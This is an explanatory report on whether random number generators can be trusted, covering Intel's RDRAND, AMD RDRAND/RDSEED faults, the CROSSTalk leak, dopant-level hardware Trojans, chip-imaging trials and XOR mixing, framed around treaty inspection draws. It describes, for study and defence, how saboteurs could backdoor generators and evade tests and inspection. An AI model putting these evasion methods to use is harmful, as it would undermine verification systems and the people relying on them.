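A strict routine could expose the fault much sooner. If staff always start the computer and run the selection program in the same way, the program may get the same process number each time, as it did on the servers in Reno. Two identical lists in a row would be easy to notice. But a few extra commands before each draw would change the process number and hide the pattern.

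The inspectorate could also create its own collection by running the program many times before using it. Each run should be on a separate computer or after a separate restart, because Linux gives out process numbers in order, and consecutive runs on one computer would not repeat a number until the count started again. A thousand such runs would almost certainly reveal a fault like Debian's. They would probably miss a 32-bit seed like LuBian's, which needs about 77,000 runs for an even chance of a match. They would not reveal a backdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, because the generator's output need never repeat.

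Someone who suspects a short seed and has a copy of the program needs only one old list to test this. They can try every seed, as Culnane and colleagues did with the Australian votes. A list from a sound generator would match the output of one of the 32,767 seeds by chance only about once in 500 million times.

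## Why is the random number generator inside a processor disputed?

Intel has built a random number generator into its processors since the Ivy Bridge models of 2012. Programs read its output with a single machine instruction, RDRAND, which AMD's processors also offer. Intel has described the design, and a firm it hired judged it sound. But a buyer has no easy way to tell whether a particular chip follows that design. Anyone could have found the Debian bug by comparing two versions of a public file, but no such file exists for the chip. Engineers disagree about how software should deal with this uncertainty.

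### From noise to RDRAND

*Analysis of Intel's Ivy Bridge Digital Random Number Generator* (Hamburg, Kocher and Marson, 2012), a review that Intel commissioned, describes the first version in detail. The entropy source is a loop of two inverters, which are gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. About three billion times a second, the circuit enters a state balanced between the two values, and thermal noise determines which value it settles on. No real circuit balances perfectly, so after each bit this one moves a little charge between two capacitors to make the opposite result slightly more likely next time.

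The chip collects the bits in blocks of 256 and counts six short patterns in each. A block passes if it has 110 to 164 ones, 47 to 83 occurrences of "01", and counts within similar limits for four longer patterns. About 1% of blocks from a perfect source would fail. These health tests are meant to catch a source that is stuck on one value or in a short cycle. They do not measure entropy, and a long repeating pattern with the right counts would pass.

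The next stage, conditioning, removes the bias. It uses the block cipher AES, with a fixed key that is the same in every chip and is not secret, to compress 256 raw bits into 128. The result should be fully random if the raw bits contain at least 128 bits of entropy. Two of these 128-bit values then seed a deterministic generator, one refreshing its key K and the other its counter V. For each output, the generator adds 1 to V and encrypts it:

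output = AES(K, V)

The chip reseeds its internal state, K and V, after at most 512 outputs. Intel's simulations suggest that it reseeds within 22 outputs even under heavy load.

RDRAND hands a program 16, 32 or 64 bits of this output and sets a one-bit marker, the carry flag, to 1 if the number is valid. If the generator has failed or cannot keep up, both the flag and the number are 0. Electronic Design's *Understanding Intel's Ivy Bridge Random Number Generator* notes that a successful 64-bit RDRAND can never return zero, a harmless side effect. Intel's current programmers' guide (2025) recommends ten retries, since ten failures in a row would almost certainly mean the processor was faulty.

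Later processors added a second instruction, RDSEED, which supplies seeds for generators written in software. In Intel's current design, the conditioner compresses 512 raw bits into each 128-bit value. It never sends the same value to both RDSEED and the deterministic generator, so a program can't learn the generator's seed by calling RDSEED.

### Why software sees only processed output

Neither instruction gives access to the raw noise. On the chips it sells, Intel disables the test connections that would expose the noise, because an attacker could also use them to read or set the generator's internal values. Instead, the chip tests itself at start-up. In the Ivy Bridge version, it runs a fixed sequence of bits through the digital stages and compares a 32-bit checksum of the result with a stored answer. It then reconnects the noise source and checks 256 blocks from it.

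This arrangement protects the internal state but makes faults harder to see. AES can turn even a constant stream into output that looks random, so tests on RDRAND's output reveal almost nothing about the noise. Hamburg and colleagues point out that with an optional filter in the design turned on, a source stuck at 1 for 96% of the time could often pass the health tests, and software could not detect the fault. The first chips did not use the filter. The reviewers calculated that even with it on, each bit would still carry nearly 0.4 bits of entropy, far more than the generator needs to start safely.

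In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips* (2013), the computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver thought Intel had good reason to stop outsiders from controlling the generator's input. But he argued that a test connection for reading its output would have defeated at least one kind of sabotage.

### What the 2012 review could check

The reviewers worked for Cryptography Research, a security company. They had Intel's documentation and could question the main developers. They built their own mathematical model of the noise circuit and analysed raw output, including measurements from 45 chips. The raw bits were uneven, with a typical chip producing one value about 56% of the time. But even on pessimistic estimates, the worst chips delivered more than the half bit of entropy per raw bit that conditioning requires.

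Hamburg and colleagues also found a large safety margin at start-up. Before the chip releases any output, it mixes at least 129 healthy blocks, or 33,024 raw bits, into the key. If each of those bits carried only 0.004 bits of entropy, the total would still be about 132 bits, enough for a 128-bit key. They concluded that programs could safely use RDRAND's output directly as keys.

However, the reviewers had no Ivy Bridge chips, so they relied on measurements that Intel made on pre-production chips and sent to them. The review also excluded side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as a chip's power use. It is good evidence that the published design works, but it could not establish that the chips sold in shops contain that design and nothing else.

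Outsiders had trouble checking even the design. Bernstein and Lange (2014), in *Randomness generation*, pointed out that three of the review's technical references were unpublished Intel documents. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *'We cannot trust' Intel and Via's chip-based crypto, FreeBSD developers say* said the review was about as objective as a mother talking about her children. The contributor also complained that the review assumed an ideal size for the capacitor adjustments. That complaint is not quite fair, because the reviewers had also modelled larger, smaller and unequal adjustments.

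The review itself advised against relying on RDRAND alone. It called combining all available entropy sources "the most prudent approach" because this avoids a single point of failure.

### The argument of 2013

Some Intel engineers gave bolder advice. David Johnston, who designed the generator, wrote in 2012 that programmers could do without software generators: "Just use the output of the RDRAND instruction wherever you need a random number." Intel engineers also pressed Linux to rely on RDRAND alone for /dev/random, the file from which programs read random numbers. Theodore Ts'o, who maintained that part of Linux, refused. He wrote in September 2013, after the newspaper reports on Snowden's documents, that he was glad he had refused.

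Two days after those reports, *Trojan hardware RDRAND* (Bernstein, 2013) described how a chip's maker could secretly replace the noise with numbers computed from a master key known only to the maker. For instance, the chip might encrypt its serial number and a counter under that key and use the result as a seed, while every later stage worked as published. The output would pass all the usual tests. Two chips would not produce matching keys, so a survey like the ones that exposed Debian's keys would find nothing. But anyone with the master key could reproduce the output by trying the possible serial numbers and counter values.

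Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had called RDRAND "public and testable" in 2011. Bernstein said this was quite wrong. He cited new research on sabotaging individual transistors and argued that even extreme reverse engineering would not reveal such sabotage. Bruce Schneier drew a similar conclusion from the same research. He said the NSA could have persuaded Intel to do this, but he had no idea whether it had.

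Nobody has shown that RDRAND contains a backdoor. Schneier called his own suspicion a conspiracy theory, and neither he nor Bernstein had evidence of intent comparable to the email and reported memos about Dual_EC_DRBG. The published design of Dual_EC_DRBG also had a visible place for a secret key, unlike RDRAND's. A backdoor of the kind Bernstein described would exist only in the silicon. It would also be less exclusive than one in Dual_EC_DRBG, because every altered chip would have to contain the master key, and a rival who extracted it could use it too.

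In September 2013, a petition asked Torvalds to remove RDRAND from /dev/random. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *Linus Says No Backdoor in Linux*, he replied that Linux used RDRAND as one of many inputs, and that it would improve the result even if the NSA had a backdoor in it. His argument is broadly right if the mixing is sound, although Taylor Hornby soon showed that a malicious RDRAND could exploit the way Linux then mixed its sources. The argument also applies only to programs that ask the operating system for random numbers. Programs that call RDRAND directly, as Intel was encouraging them to do, get no protection from Linux's other sources, and Bernstein was at least as worried about these.

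Johnston defended the chip itself, saying that he and several test engineers had examined the generator with electron microscopes and fine probes and knew that nobody had subverted the design. He also said that nobody had pressured him to weaken it. His testimony is some evidence, since few people were better placed to know. But it covers only the chips they examined, and a factory could alter a small batch without the designer's knowledge. Johnston himself recommended multiple entropy sources for critical systems.

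He also argued that anyone able to subvert an Intel processor would have better targets than RDRAND, such as its memory protection or its microcode (the built-in, updatable instructions that control how it works). This is the best reply to the critics, because if the processor is subverted, avoiding RDRAND does not make the computer safe. The same processor still handles every key and message.

Tampering with a processor's random number generator is harder to detect than most other kinds of tampering. If a processor adds two numbers wrongly, a processor from another manufacturer will give a different answer. If it corrupts an encrypted message, the recipient can't read it. But a random number has no correct value to compare it with, so a predictable one can go unnoticed indefinitely.

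A saboteur could evade some of these comparisons with a trigger. For example, a processor might switch off its memory protection only when it receives a particular 128-bit value, which no tester would hit by chance. But the attacker then has to deliver that value to the target, and the intrusion may leave traces. An attacker who exploits a predictable generator, as with the altered point in Juniper's firewalls, doesn't need to contact the target. However, this attack fails if the system mixes the generator's output well with other sources of randomness.

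Johnston's reply is therefore a good reason not to assume that software is safe just because it avoids RDRAND, but it doesn't justify relying on RDRAND alone. The counter-reply is especially strong for a computer that only draws an inspection list. If the computer has no network connection, a hidden way to read its memory from outside is of little use, but a cheat would still want to know its random numbers in advance.

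### How operating systems responded

The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, decided in 2013 to stop trusting the generators in Intel's and Via's processors as direct sources. FreeBSD now mixes their output with other sources before programs receive it. Bernstein and Lange noted in 2014 that Intel's own reviewers had recommended this. They also favored mixing as protection against ordinary failures. If RDRAND stops working, a program that depends on it must keep retrying, use bad data or give up. Intel had described such failures as rare without giving a figure.

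Linux faced a harder choice about start-up, when a computer has gathered little entropy and programs that ask for secure random numbers may have to wait. Linux could avoid the delay by treating RDRAND's output as fully random, but only by trusting the manufacturer. The Register's *Linux 4.19 lets you declare your trust in AMD, IBM and Intel* describes the compromise that Ts'o proposed in 2018, a setting called RANDOM_TRUST_CPU that lets whoever builds a copy of Linux decide. It covers IBM's processors as well as Intel's and AMD's. Ts'o said that this spared the kernel's developers from having to trust some governments and not others, though he doubted that the companies and volunteers who distribute Linux would welcome having to decide instead.

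In 2024 Linux went further and made RDRAND mandatory for confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a physical one, often in a cloud company's data centre. A confidential one uses special hardware to keep its contents secret from whoever operates the physical machine. According to Phoronix's *CoCo VMs On Linux Will Now Panic If RdRand Is Broken*, Linux now tries to get 256 bits from RDRAND when such a machine starts, and halts if it cannot. Jason Donenfeld, who wrote the change, explained that mixing in other sources would add little because a malicious operator can see or alter nearly all of them, which leaves only RDRAND.

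The rule protects against a generator that reports failure, but not against one that returns predictable numbers with the carry flag set to 1, so the user still has to trust the processor's maker. A treaty monitor who ran software on an inspected party's computers would have to place similar trust in that party's hardware.

### Constant numbers from AMD chips

RDRAND's known faults have all been accidents, as far as anyone has shown. Leung reported the longest-running one in October 2014, in *rdrand instruction fails after resume on AMD family 22 CPU*. After waking from sleep, a laptop could no longer create keys or make SSH connections. Telling OpenSSL to ignore RDRAND fixed the problem. According to LinuxReviews' *RDRAND stops returning random values on older AMD CPUs after suspend* (2019), the affected chips returned only ones, while the carry flag still indicated success. This probably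 explains OpenSSL's error message, "too many iterations". When OpenSSL needs a number below some limit, it discards any draw that is too high and tries again, and a number made up of only ones is always too high.

By December 2014 OpenSSL had stopped using RDRAND, which made Leung's programs work again but left the fault in place for other software. The fault resurfaced in 2019 in systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux computers. That August, Lendacky (2019), in *[PATCH] x86/CPU/AMD*, proposed making Linux hide RDRAND from programs on two families of AMD processors. Lendacky, who worked for AMD, blamed the BIOS (the computer's built-in start-up software) for failing to restore the generator when the machine woke from sleep.

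One developer asked whether this was the backdoor that people had feared. Ts'o replied that neglect was enough to explain it, and the developer agreed that a constant output could not count as a backdoor. In the same discussion, Lutomirski (2019) asked AMD to document precisely what went wrong, since according to its manual a carry flag of 1 meant a valid number. Linux adopted the change later that month, almost five years after Leung's report.

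Kjellström (2020), in *Some AMD cpus with RDRAND fail to produce random numbers after suspend/resume*, points out that AMD had a second RDRAND fault at about the same time. On its new Ryzen 3000 processors, RDRAND returned all ones even if the computer had never slept. This also stopped programs from working, so users noticed quickly. AMD had a microcode fix in July 2019, but users had to wait for their motherboard manufacturers to include it in BIOS updates. People were still discussing the fault in the mailing-list thread *0xFFFFFFFF is the loneliest number that you'll ever do* after an October article about it.

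### The leak between cores

In 2020 researchers disclosed a fault that affected the secrecy of Intel's random numbers, not their quality. Modern processors have several cores, which can run different people's programs at the same time but share one random number generator. *CROSSTalk*, a paper from the university security group VUSec in Amsterdam, describes how the generator's output passed through a small shared memory called a staging buffer and stayed there afterwards. A program on one core could use a known type of attack to read what the generator had just delivered to another core.

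The team found the leak with a tool they built to observe what complex instructions do outside the core that runs them. They demonstrated it against an SGX enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor meant to keep secrets even from the operating system. After the enclave made a single digital signature, the attackers used the leaked random number behind it to recover the private key. The same weakness exposed DSA keys on Debian machines.

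VUSec told Intel in September 2018 that the buffer leaked data, and showed in July 2019 that the leak exposed the output of RDRAND and RDSEED. Intel released a microcode update in June 2020. The updated processor locks access to memory while it handles a random number, and clears the buffer before it unlocks access. Because this is slow, Intel applied it only to RDRAND, RDSEED and one instruction that fetches SGX keys, so other data can still leak through the buffer. Intel's *Special Register Buffer Data Sampling* lists some desktop and laptop processors and the Xeon E3 server line as affected, but no other Xeons.

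Testing the generator could not have revealed this leak, because the numbers were unpredictable until somebody read them. For an inspection draw, it would matter whether any other program was running on the same processor.

### Zeros from AMD's Zen 5

The most recent serious fault affected RDSEED on AMD's Zen 5 processors. On 16 October 2025, Price (2025), in *[PATCH] x86/amd* reported that more than 10% of the values RDSEED marked as successful were zero. A sound generator would produce a 32-bit zero about once in 4.3 billion tries. Price triggered the fault reliably by running two tasks on every core, one calling RDSEED constantly and the other helping to fill and use about 90% of the memory.

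In March of that year, Paulyshka (2025), in *[PATCH 0/2] x86/rdrand*, had already described a similar fault in an older AMD design, on which RDRAND worked but RDSEED produced a constant value.

AMD confirmed the Zen 5 fault a week after Price's report and found that it affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED but not the 64-bit form. Until they had an update, users could switch to the 64-bit form, hide RDSEED from software or treat every zero as a failure. AMD released new microcode for its EPYC 9005 server processors on 28 October and fixes for most other models in November and December. Linux's fix checks whether the processor has the new microcode, and Price (2025), in *x86/CPU/AMD*, records that it was merged on 28 October. Fixes can take a long time to reach users. Zaiden (2026), in *Apply fixes for CVE-2025-62626 Solution*, shows that Ubuntu's bug tracker still listed the work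 as "New" in May 2026.

Linux's own random numbers were probably never at risk. Donenfeld calculated that the kernel takes 768 bits from RDSEED before it first supplies random numbers to a program. Losing a tenth of them would leave roughly 690, and the kernel needs only 256. This estimate is pessimistic because Linux also mixes in other sources. A program that called RDSEED directly and used a single 32-bit value had no such margin.

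Donenfeld was more concerned about RDRAND, which draws its seeds from the same source. Donenfeld (2025), in *[PATCH v2] x86/amd*, later asked AMD to check whether the fault could put runs of zeros into the deterministic generator's key. He warned that RDRAND's output would still look random and that outsiders would struggle to detect the problem. AMD's bulletin names only the two short forms of RDSEED as affected, but Donenfeld's question supports the argument that there is no correct value to check a random number against. Price could see the zeros because RDSEED returned them directly, whereas AES would have hidden the same zeros in RDRAND's key.

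The fault also led at least one Intel engineer, Thiago Macieira, to change his mind. He works on Qt, a widely used application toolkit that called the hardware instructions directly. One of his concerns was that programs might use up the operating system's supply of entropy. Donenfeld assured him in November 2025 that this could not happen, and Macieira said he would remove the direct calls.

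## Could testing, code review or taking chips apart reveal a subverted generator?

Price found the fault in AMD's Zen 5 chips because zeros are easy to recognise. A saboteur would avoid such an obvious sign, so a buyer who suspects sabotage has to check more than the output. The easiest check is to run a test program. The most laborious is to photograph the circuits with an electron microscope, which takes days and destroys the chip. Each method finds some kinds of sabotage, but a supplier who knows what the buyer will check can design sabotage that those checks will miss.

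### Testing the output

Suppose a supplier builds a device that ignores its noise source and encrypts a counter with the AES cipher, using a 128-bit key k. The outputs are AES(k, 1), AES(k, 2), AES(k, 3) and so on. The supplier keeps a copy of k, so it can compute every output. A buyer who runs the standard NIST suite on a million bits tests about 7,800 of these outputs.

A statistical test is a program that reads a generator's output and returns pass or fail. A test that failed this device noticeably more often than it failed real coin flips could tell AES output from random bits without the key. Cryptographers would count that as a break of AES, and no practical way to do it is publicly known. The device therefore passes any practical test about as often as a perfect generator would, and more or better tests don't help the buyer unless one of them breaks AES.

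One small theoretical difference is that the device never repeats a 128-bit block, because every counter value encrypts to a different one, whereas a random source eventually would. But in 2^32 blocks, or about 69 gigabytes of output, a random source has only one chance in 2^65 of a repeat, so the buyer learns practically nothing from seeing none.

Tests on the raw noise are more useful for catching accidental faults, because the noise has not yet passed through a cipher that would hide a stuck or badly biased source. They are less useful against sabotage, because a supplier who can replace the noise with AES output can also give that output the slight unevenness that engineers expect from a real circuit.

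### Self-tests and certification

Certification by an outside laboratory and self-tests that compare a result with a stored answer can catch a damaged circuit or a programming mistake. A test with controlled inputs could have caught the Debian bug. Given two different seeds, with everything else the same, including the process number, the altered OpenSSL would have produced identical outputs.

Certification has a poor record with the failures described so far. It missed that one generator in Juniper's firewalls never ran and that OpenSSL's version of Dual_EC_DRBG was broken. In other certified products, Dual_EC_DRBG worked as specified, but the specification itself was flawed. Checking a generator's output against a stored answer also doesn't protect against an intruder who can rewrite that answer, as the one at Juniper did.

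### Reading the code

Code review can find weaknesses that no test of the output would reveal. Culnane and colleagues found the short seed in the Australian voting software by reading its source code, and Shumow and Ferguson saw from the published specification alone that Dual_EC_DRBG could have a secret key.

In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz distinguishes two ways for treaty parties to check equipment. In an exact comparison, they compare a program with a copy they already trust and reject it if a single bit differs. If they have no trusted copy, they need a functional comparison, in which they work out what the program does and check that it does everything in the agreed requirements and nothing else.

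Brotz suggests making functional comparisons at every stage of development, first between the requirements and the source code, then between the source code and the compiled program. The parties can then use the approved program for exact comparisons, which leave very little uncertainty. Functional comparisons leave some doubt, and in many cases the tools for them do not exist yet.

A functional comparison cannot show whether a generator like Dual_EC_DRBG has a backdoor, because the generator performs the same steps whether or not anyone knows d, the secret number that relates its two public curve points.

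Reviewers also need to know that the program on the machine was compiled from the source code they read. They can check this if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Outsiders can then compile the code themselves and compare their file with the one on the machine. This would expose a change that an intruder made only on the manufacturer's build server, but not one already in the source.

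It would also miss sabotage by the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the problem in a 1984 lecture. A compiler can secretly add a backdoor when it compiles one particular program. It can also recognise its own source code and add the same trick to every new copy of itself. The source code of both programs then looks clean. Everyone who uses that compiler gets the same sabotaged file, so a reproducible build appears to confirm that the file is sound.

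One defence uses a second, unrelated compiler. Reviewers compile the suspect compiler's source code with both the suspect compiler and the second one. This gives two new compilers, which may differ as files but should behave identically, since they come from the same source. Each new compiler then compiles that source again, and the two resulting files should match bit for bit. If they don't, the reviewers have to find out why. A match is good evidence against a hidden trick unless both original compilers contain the same one, which is less likely if they come from rival parties.

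Tampering can change what a program does when it runs, even if its code and compiler are sound. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, showed this on a radiation detector similar to one that inspectors have used on nuclear weapons. They replaced functions in a software library that the measurement program used but left the program itself unchanged, so its hash would have stayed the same. In one scenario, the altered library duplicated 10% of the gamma rays recorded during the hour of the inspection, so that a host could remove a tenth of the material from a warhead and keep it.

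To detect tampering, the inspector runs the equipment on a secret, random series of settings, including different clock times, before the host has access to it. The inspector later repeats the series and compares the results. The method detected both kinds of tampering it was tested on. But it needs a first run on equipment that nobody has altered, so it can't detect a change that the supplier made at the start. It also suits radiation detectors better than random number generators, because a working generator gives different numbers in each run. The inspector can compare only the statistics of those numbers, and a subverted generator can imitate them by using a cipher with a secret key.

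### Constants that only look random

An unexplained constant is suspicious, and the usual remedy is to derive it from a hash that anyone can recompute. Several standards published since 2000 define elliptic curves this way, taking the numbers in the curve equation from the hash of a published seed. Many of them call the curves "verifiably random". The BADA55 Research Team objects that checking such a curve confirms only that its numbers come from the seed's hash, so the curve would still pass if its designer had tried a billion seeds and kept the most convenient one. The group generated about 250 such curves to show how much freedom this leaves a designer.

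*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses how much this freedom would help a saboteur who knew of a weakness in some curves that the public believed to be safe. The weakness is hypothetical, and the paper is not evidence that anyone has sabotaged a curve in this way. According to the published version (2015), how hard it is to find a suitable curve depends heavily on what the public will accept as a fair choice.

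*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives the arithmetic. If a fraction ε of curves has the weakness and the designer can choose from N curves, the chance that at least one is weak is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

which is close to Nε as long as Nε is small. With ε equal to one in a million, a single random curve is almost certainly safe. A designer who can choose from a million curves has a 63% chance of finding a weak one.

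Asking for a natural-looking seed, such as the digits of π, reduces N, but not to one. The designer could use e or the square root of 2 instead, or vary the hash function, the number of digits, and the rule for what to try next if the first result is unsuitable. Ten constants, five hash functions, five lengths and four rules give 1,000 combinations, and the designer can present any of them as the obvious choice.

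This kind of search works only if the saboteur can recognise a weak value. Hashing a phrase would therefore still have been a good way to generate Q for Dual_EC_DRBG, because no choice of phrase would have revealed d.

An inspection list is different, because a host can see at once whether a list suits it. Suppose a host is hiding something at 30 of 100 sites and inspectors visit ten. A single honest draw has a 2.3% chance of missing all 30. If the host can choose which of 100 innocent-looking phrases will seed the draw, it has about a 90% chance of finding one that misses them all. The parties can remove this choice by naming a future lottery as the source of the seed, as in Eastlake's procedure.

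### A generator altered inside the chip

Even correct code depends on a chip that somebody else made. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* how little a factory would have to change to ruin a generator. (A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip.) Bernstein and Schneier cited this research in the argument about RDRAND. The team worked on a design derived from Intel's published one, not on an Intel chip. They changed only the doping of some existing transistors (the impurities that determine how each part of the silicon conducts) and added no wires or transistors.

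The change fixed the generator's AES key and all but 32 bits of its 128-bit counter at values the saboteur knew. Each 128-bit output therefore had at most 32 bits of entropy, and a saboteur who could test a billion possibilities a second would find it in about four seconds. The output still came from AES and passed every test in the NIST suite.

The altered generator could also pass its own start-up test. A random error has about one chance in 4.3 billion of producing the right 32-bit checksum, so the test is very good at catching defects. But Becker and colleagues pointed out that a saboteur who knows the test's fixed input can choose the constants to produce the right checksum. The test still catches ordinary defects, so nobody has a reason to suspect it.

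*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) proposes changing self-tests to address this weakness. The factory would find it much harder to prepare a matching answer if it could not know the test input in advance. According to the paper, a factory can also alter any circuit added to detect Trojans so that it never raises an alarm.

A simple search for repeated output blocks can catch the 32-bit version, although the NIST suite does not include this check. As with LuBian's 32-bit seed, about 77,000 outputs have an even chance of containing a repeat. If the saboteur left 64 bits unfixed, the same chance would require about five billion blocks, or 81 gigabytes. That is still practical to collect, while the saboteur's own search would take four billion times longer. However, this check would not catch a chip that encrypted a counter under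 a secret key, because its blocks would never repeat.

In a second experiment, the team changed two gates in an encryption circuit so that its power consumption revealed the secret key. The circuit's outputs all remained correct, so no test of them could have detected the change.

Buyers can also compare a chip's power use or timing with that of a chip they trust. Becker and colleagues note that this comparison typically misses changes smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the whole design. Buyers also have to establish that the reference chip has not been subverted, which usually means taking at least one chip apart.

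### Looking at the circuits

Becker and colleagues thought their change would be extremely hard to see under a microscope, because it left the wires and the outlines of the transistors the same. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that doping can be seen under an electron microscope or an ion beam, because contacts on differently doped silicon differ in brightness. They examined a specially made chip that used the same principle to hide its design from competitors.

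This disproved the claim that such changes are practically invisible, but it didn't make them easy to find in a large chip. Inspectors would need images of this quality for the whole area they wanted to check, and the process destroys the chip.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest public trial of chip inspection, which looked for a simpler kind of change. Most digital chips consist of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each carry out a simple operation such as AND or NOT. A saboteur can add a cell in an empty space or replace one cell with another. The trial covered four chips with 3.4 million cells in total, whose smallest features ranged from 90 down to 28 nanometres (nm).

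The researchers could not alter finished chips, so a red team made ten changes to each chip's design file. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a blue team didn't know what the changes were or where to look. It removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope, and had software compare every cell with the design file.

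The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. The three it missed were among the 24 replaced cells, and all were on the 28 nm chip. The software raised 517 false alarms, which people have to check by eye. Some came from dust, and on the smallest chip a single speck could cover a whole row of cells.

Photographing each chip took between 23 and 53 hours, and the comparison took another two to five. The areas photographed were only about one to two square millimetres. At the speed Puschner and colleagues reached on the 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about five months to photograph 100 square millimetres. Faster microscopes exist. Inspectors could also photograph only the generator, but they would then miss a change elsewhere that affected its output.

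### Cells that look alike

The red team had picked its changes at random, so the trial did not show how well inspection works against a saboteur who chooses cells that look alike. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) returned to the same images to find this out and to learn why the 28 nm chip had been so difficult. The images might have been too poor, which better microscopes would solve, or some cells might look the same.

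Their method uses vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots in images taken from the back of the chip. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and other noise. They then scored every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, from 0 for no matching dots to 1 for a perfect match.

The new method found all 24 replacements, including the three that the first study had missed. It raised fewer false alarms on two of the chips but far more on the 65 nm chip, where the software often mistook bright flaws in the images for vias.

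| Chip | Replaced cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

But some cells with different functions had identical patterns of dots. There were five such pairs on the 28 nm chip, one each on the 90 nm and 40 nm chips, and none on the 65 nm chip, where the closest pair scored 0.97. Most of the pairs that looked most alike on the four chips were cells that give opposite outputs for the same input. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes it on unchanged.

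To see what a saboteur could do with such pairs, the team altered the design of a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully trusted. The team did not manufacture the altered designs or try the method on a random number generator. Ordinary use could also reveal this particular change, because programs would succeed at operations that the processor should refuse.

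Dorschel and colleagues propose that designers avoid the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs on the 28 nm chip. A factory could still insert one of these cells, but the design would contain no lookalike for it to replace, so the change would be visible. When the team redesigned the processor without the nine types, its area, speed and power use each changed by less than 0.05%.

The remedy must be applied before manufacture, so it cannot help a buyer whose chip already contains lookalike cells. It also covers only swaps between standard cells, and the study did not consider changes to doping. The study examined only four sets of cells, none smaller than 28 nm. The team expects lookalikes to be more common in newer chips but has not tested this.

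### Combining the checks

Designers can also try to lay out a chip so that the factory has less opportunity to add malicious circuitry. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to protect 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even the best-protected layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

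*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a University of Oxford survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about chipmaking as a whole. It covers possible attacks from design to manufacture and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose sabotage would do the most harm. Because manufacturers are secretive about their methods, it also proposes neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data without revealing trade secrets. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues hope that even rival states could use such a system to cooperate on AI governance.

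*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips with built-in mechanisms for enforcing agreements, shows how layers of protection could make sabotage harder. Attackers might have to compromise several machines in a factory without the overseers noticing, alter particular batches, and steer those batches to a testing facility they also controlled. The altered chips would still have to escape random selection for a final examination, or pass it. The attack includes compromising the random process that assigns chips to testing facilities, so the overseers need a trustworthy random number generator to check the others.

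Extra checks help only if they don't all miss the same changes. If three independent checks each miss a change one time in five, all three miss it less than 1% of the time. But microscope inspection compares a chip with its design file, and both Puschner's and Dorschel's teams assumed that the design could be trusted. If the supplier designed the chip and put a secret key in the file, the chip would match the file, and even a perfect inspection would miss the backdoor. The buyer would also need to review the design and get an explanation for every constant in it.

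The methods appear here roughly in order of cost:

| Method | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | Stuck, biased or visibly patterned output | Output from a good cipher under a key the supplier knows |
| Search for repeated outputs | Short seeds and heavily reduced internal states | A secret key with a counter that never repeats |
| Self-tests and certification | Defects and departures from the standard | A backdoor in the standard, or a change made to give the expected answer |
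| Recomputing a constant from its published seed | A constant that does not match its stated origin | A constant picked from many candidates for a weakness that its designer can recognise |
| Reproducible builds | A program that differs from its source code | A flaw in the source, or a dishonest compiler that everyone uses |
| Replaying secret test inputs | Tampering after the first run | Sabotage already present in the first run |
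| Code and design review | Short seeds, missing steps and room for a secret key | Whether anyone holds the key, and errors that reviewers overlook |
| Microscope comparison with the design file | Added cells and most replaced cells | Lookalike cells, most changes to doping, and a backdoor in the design itself |
| Imaging that shows doping | Changes to doping, as shown on a test chip | A backdoor in the design itself, or changes in any area not photographed |

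## Does mixing several sources protect against a bad one?

Since none of these checks can prove that a generator has no backdoor, a cautious buyer might combine numbers from several generators. Torvalds relied on this idea when he defended Linux's use of RDRAND. Combining gives complete protection in one simple case, but the proof depends on conditions that real systems, including Linux, have not always met.

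### Why XOR works, and when it fails

The exclusive-or, or XOR, of two strings of bits has a 0 wherever they agree and a 1 wherever they differ. Suppose X is a string of n bits from a good source, so that all 2^n values are equally likely. Y is a string of the same length from a suspect source, and X is independent of Y, meaning that knowing Y doesn't change the odds for X. Let Z = X XOR Y. If Y has the value y, then Z can equal a particular string z only if X equals z XOR y. That is a single string, so

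P(Z = z | Y = y) = P(X = z XOR y) = 2^−n

The answer is the same for every y, so Z is uniform whatever Y is, and knowing Y reveals nothing about Z. This holds even if Y is all zeros or comes from a backdoored generator whose owner can predict every bit.

The same argument applies to site numbers. If two parties each pick a number from 0 to 99 and the site number is the remainder when their sum is divided by 100, the result is fair as long as one party chose uniformly and independently of the other.

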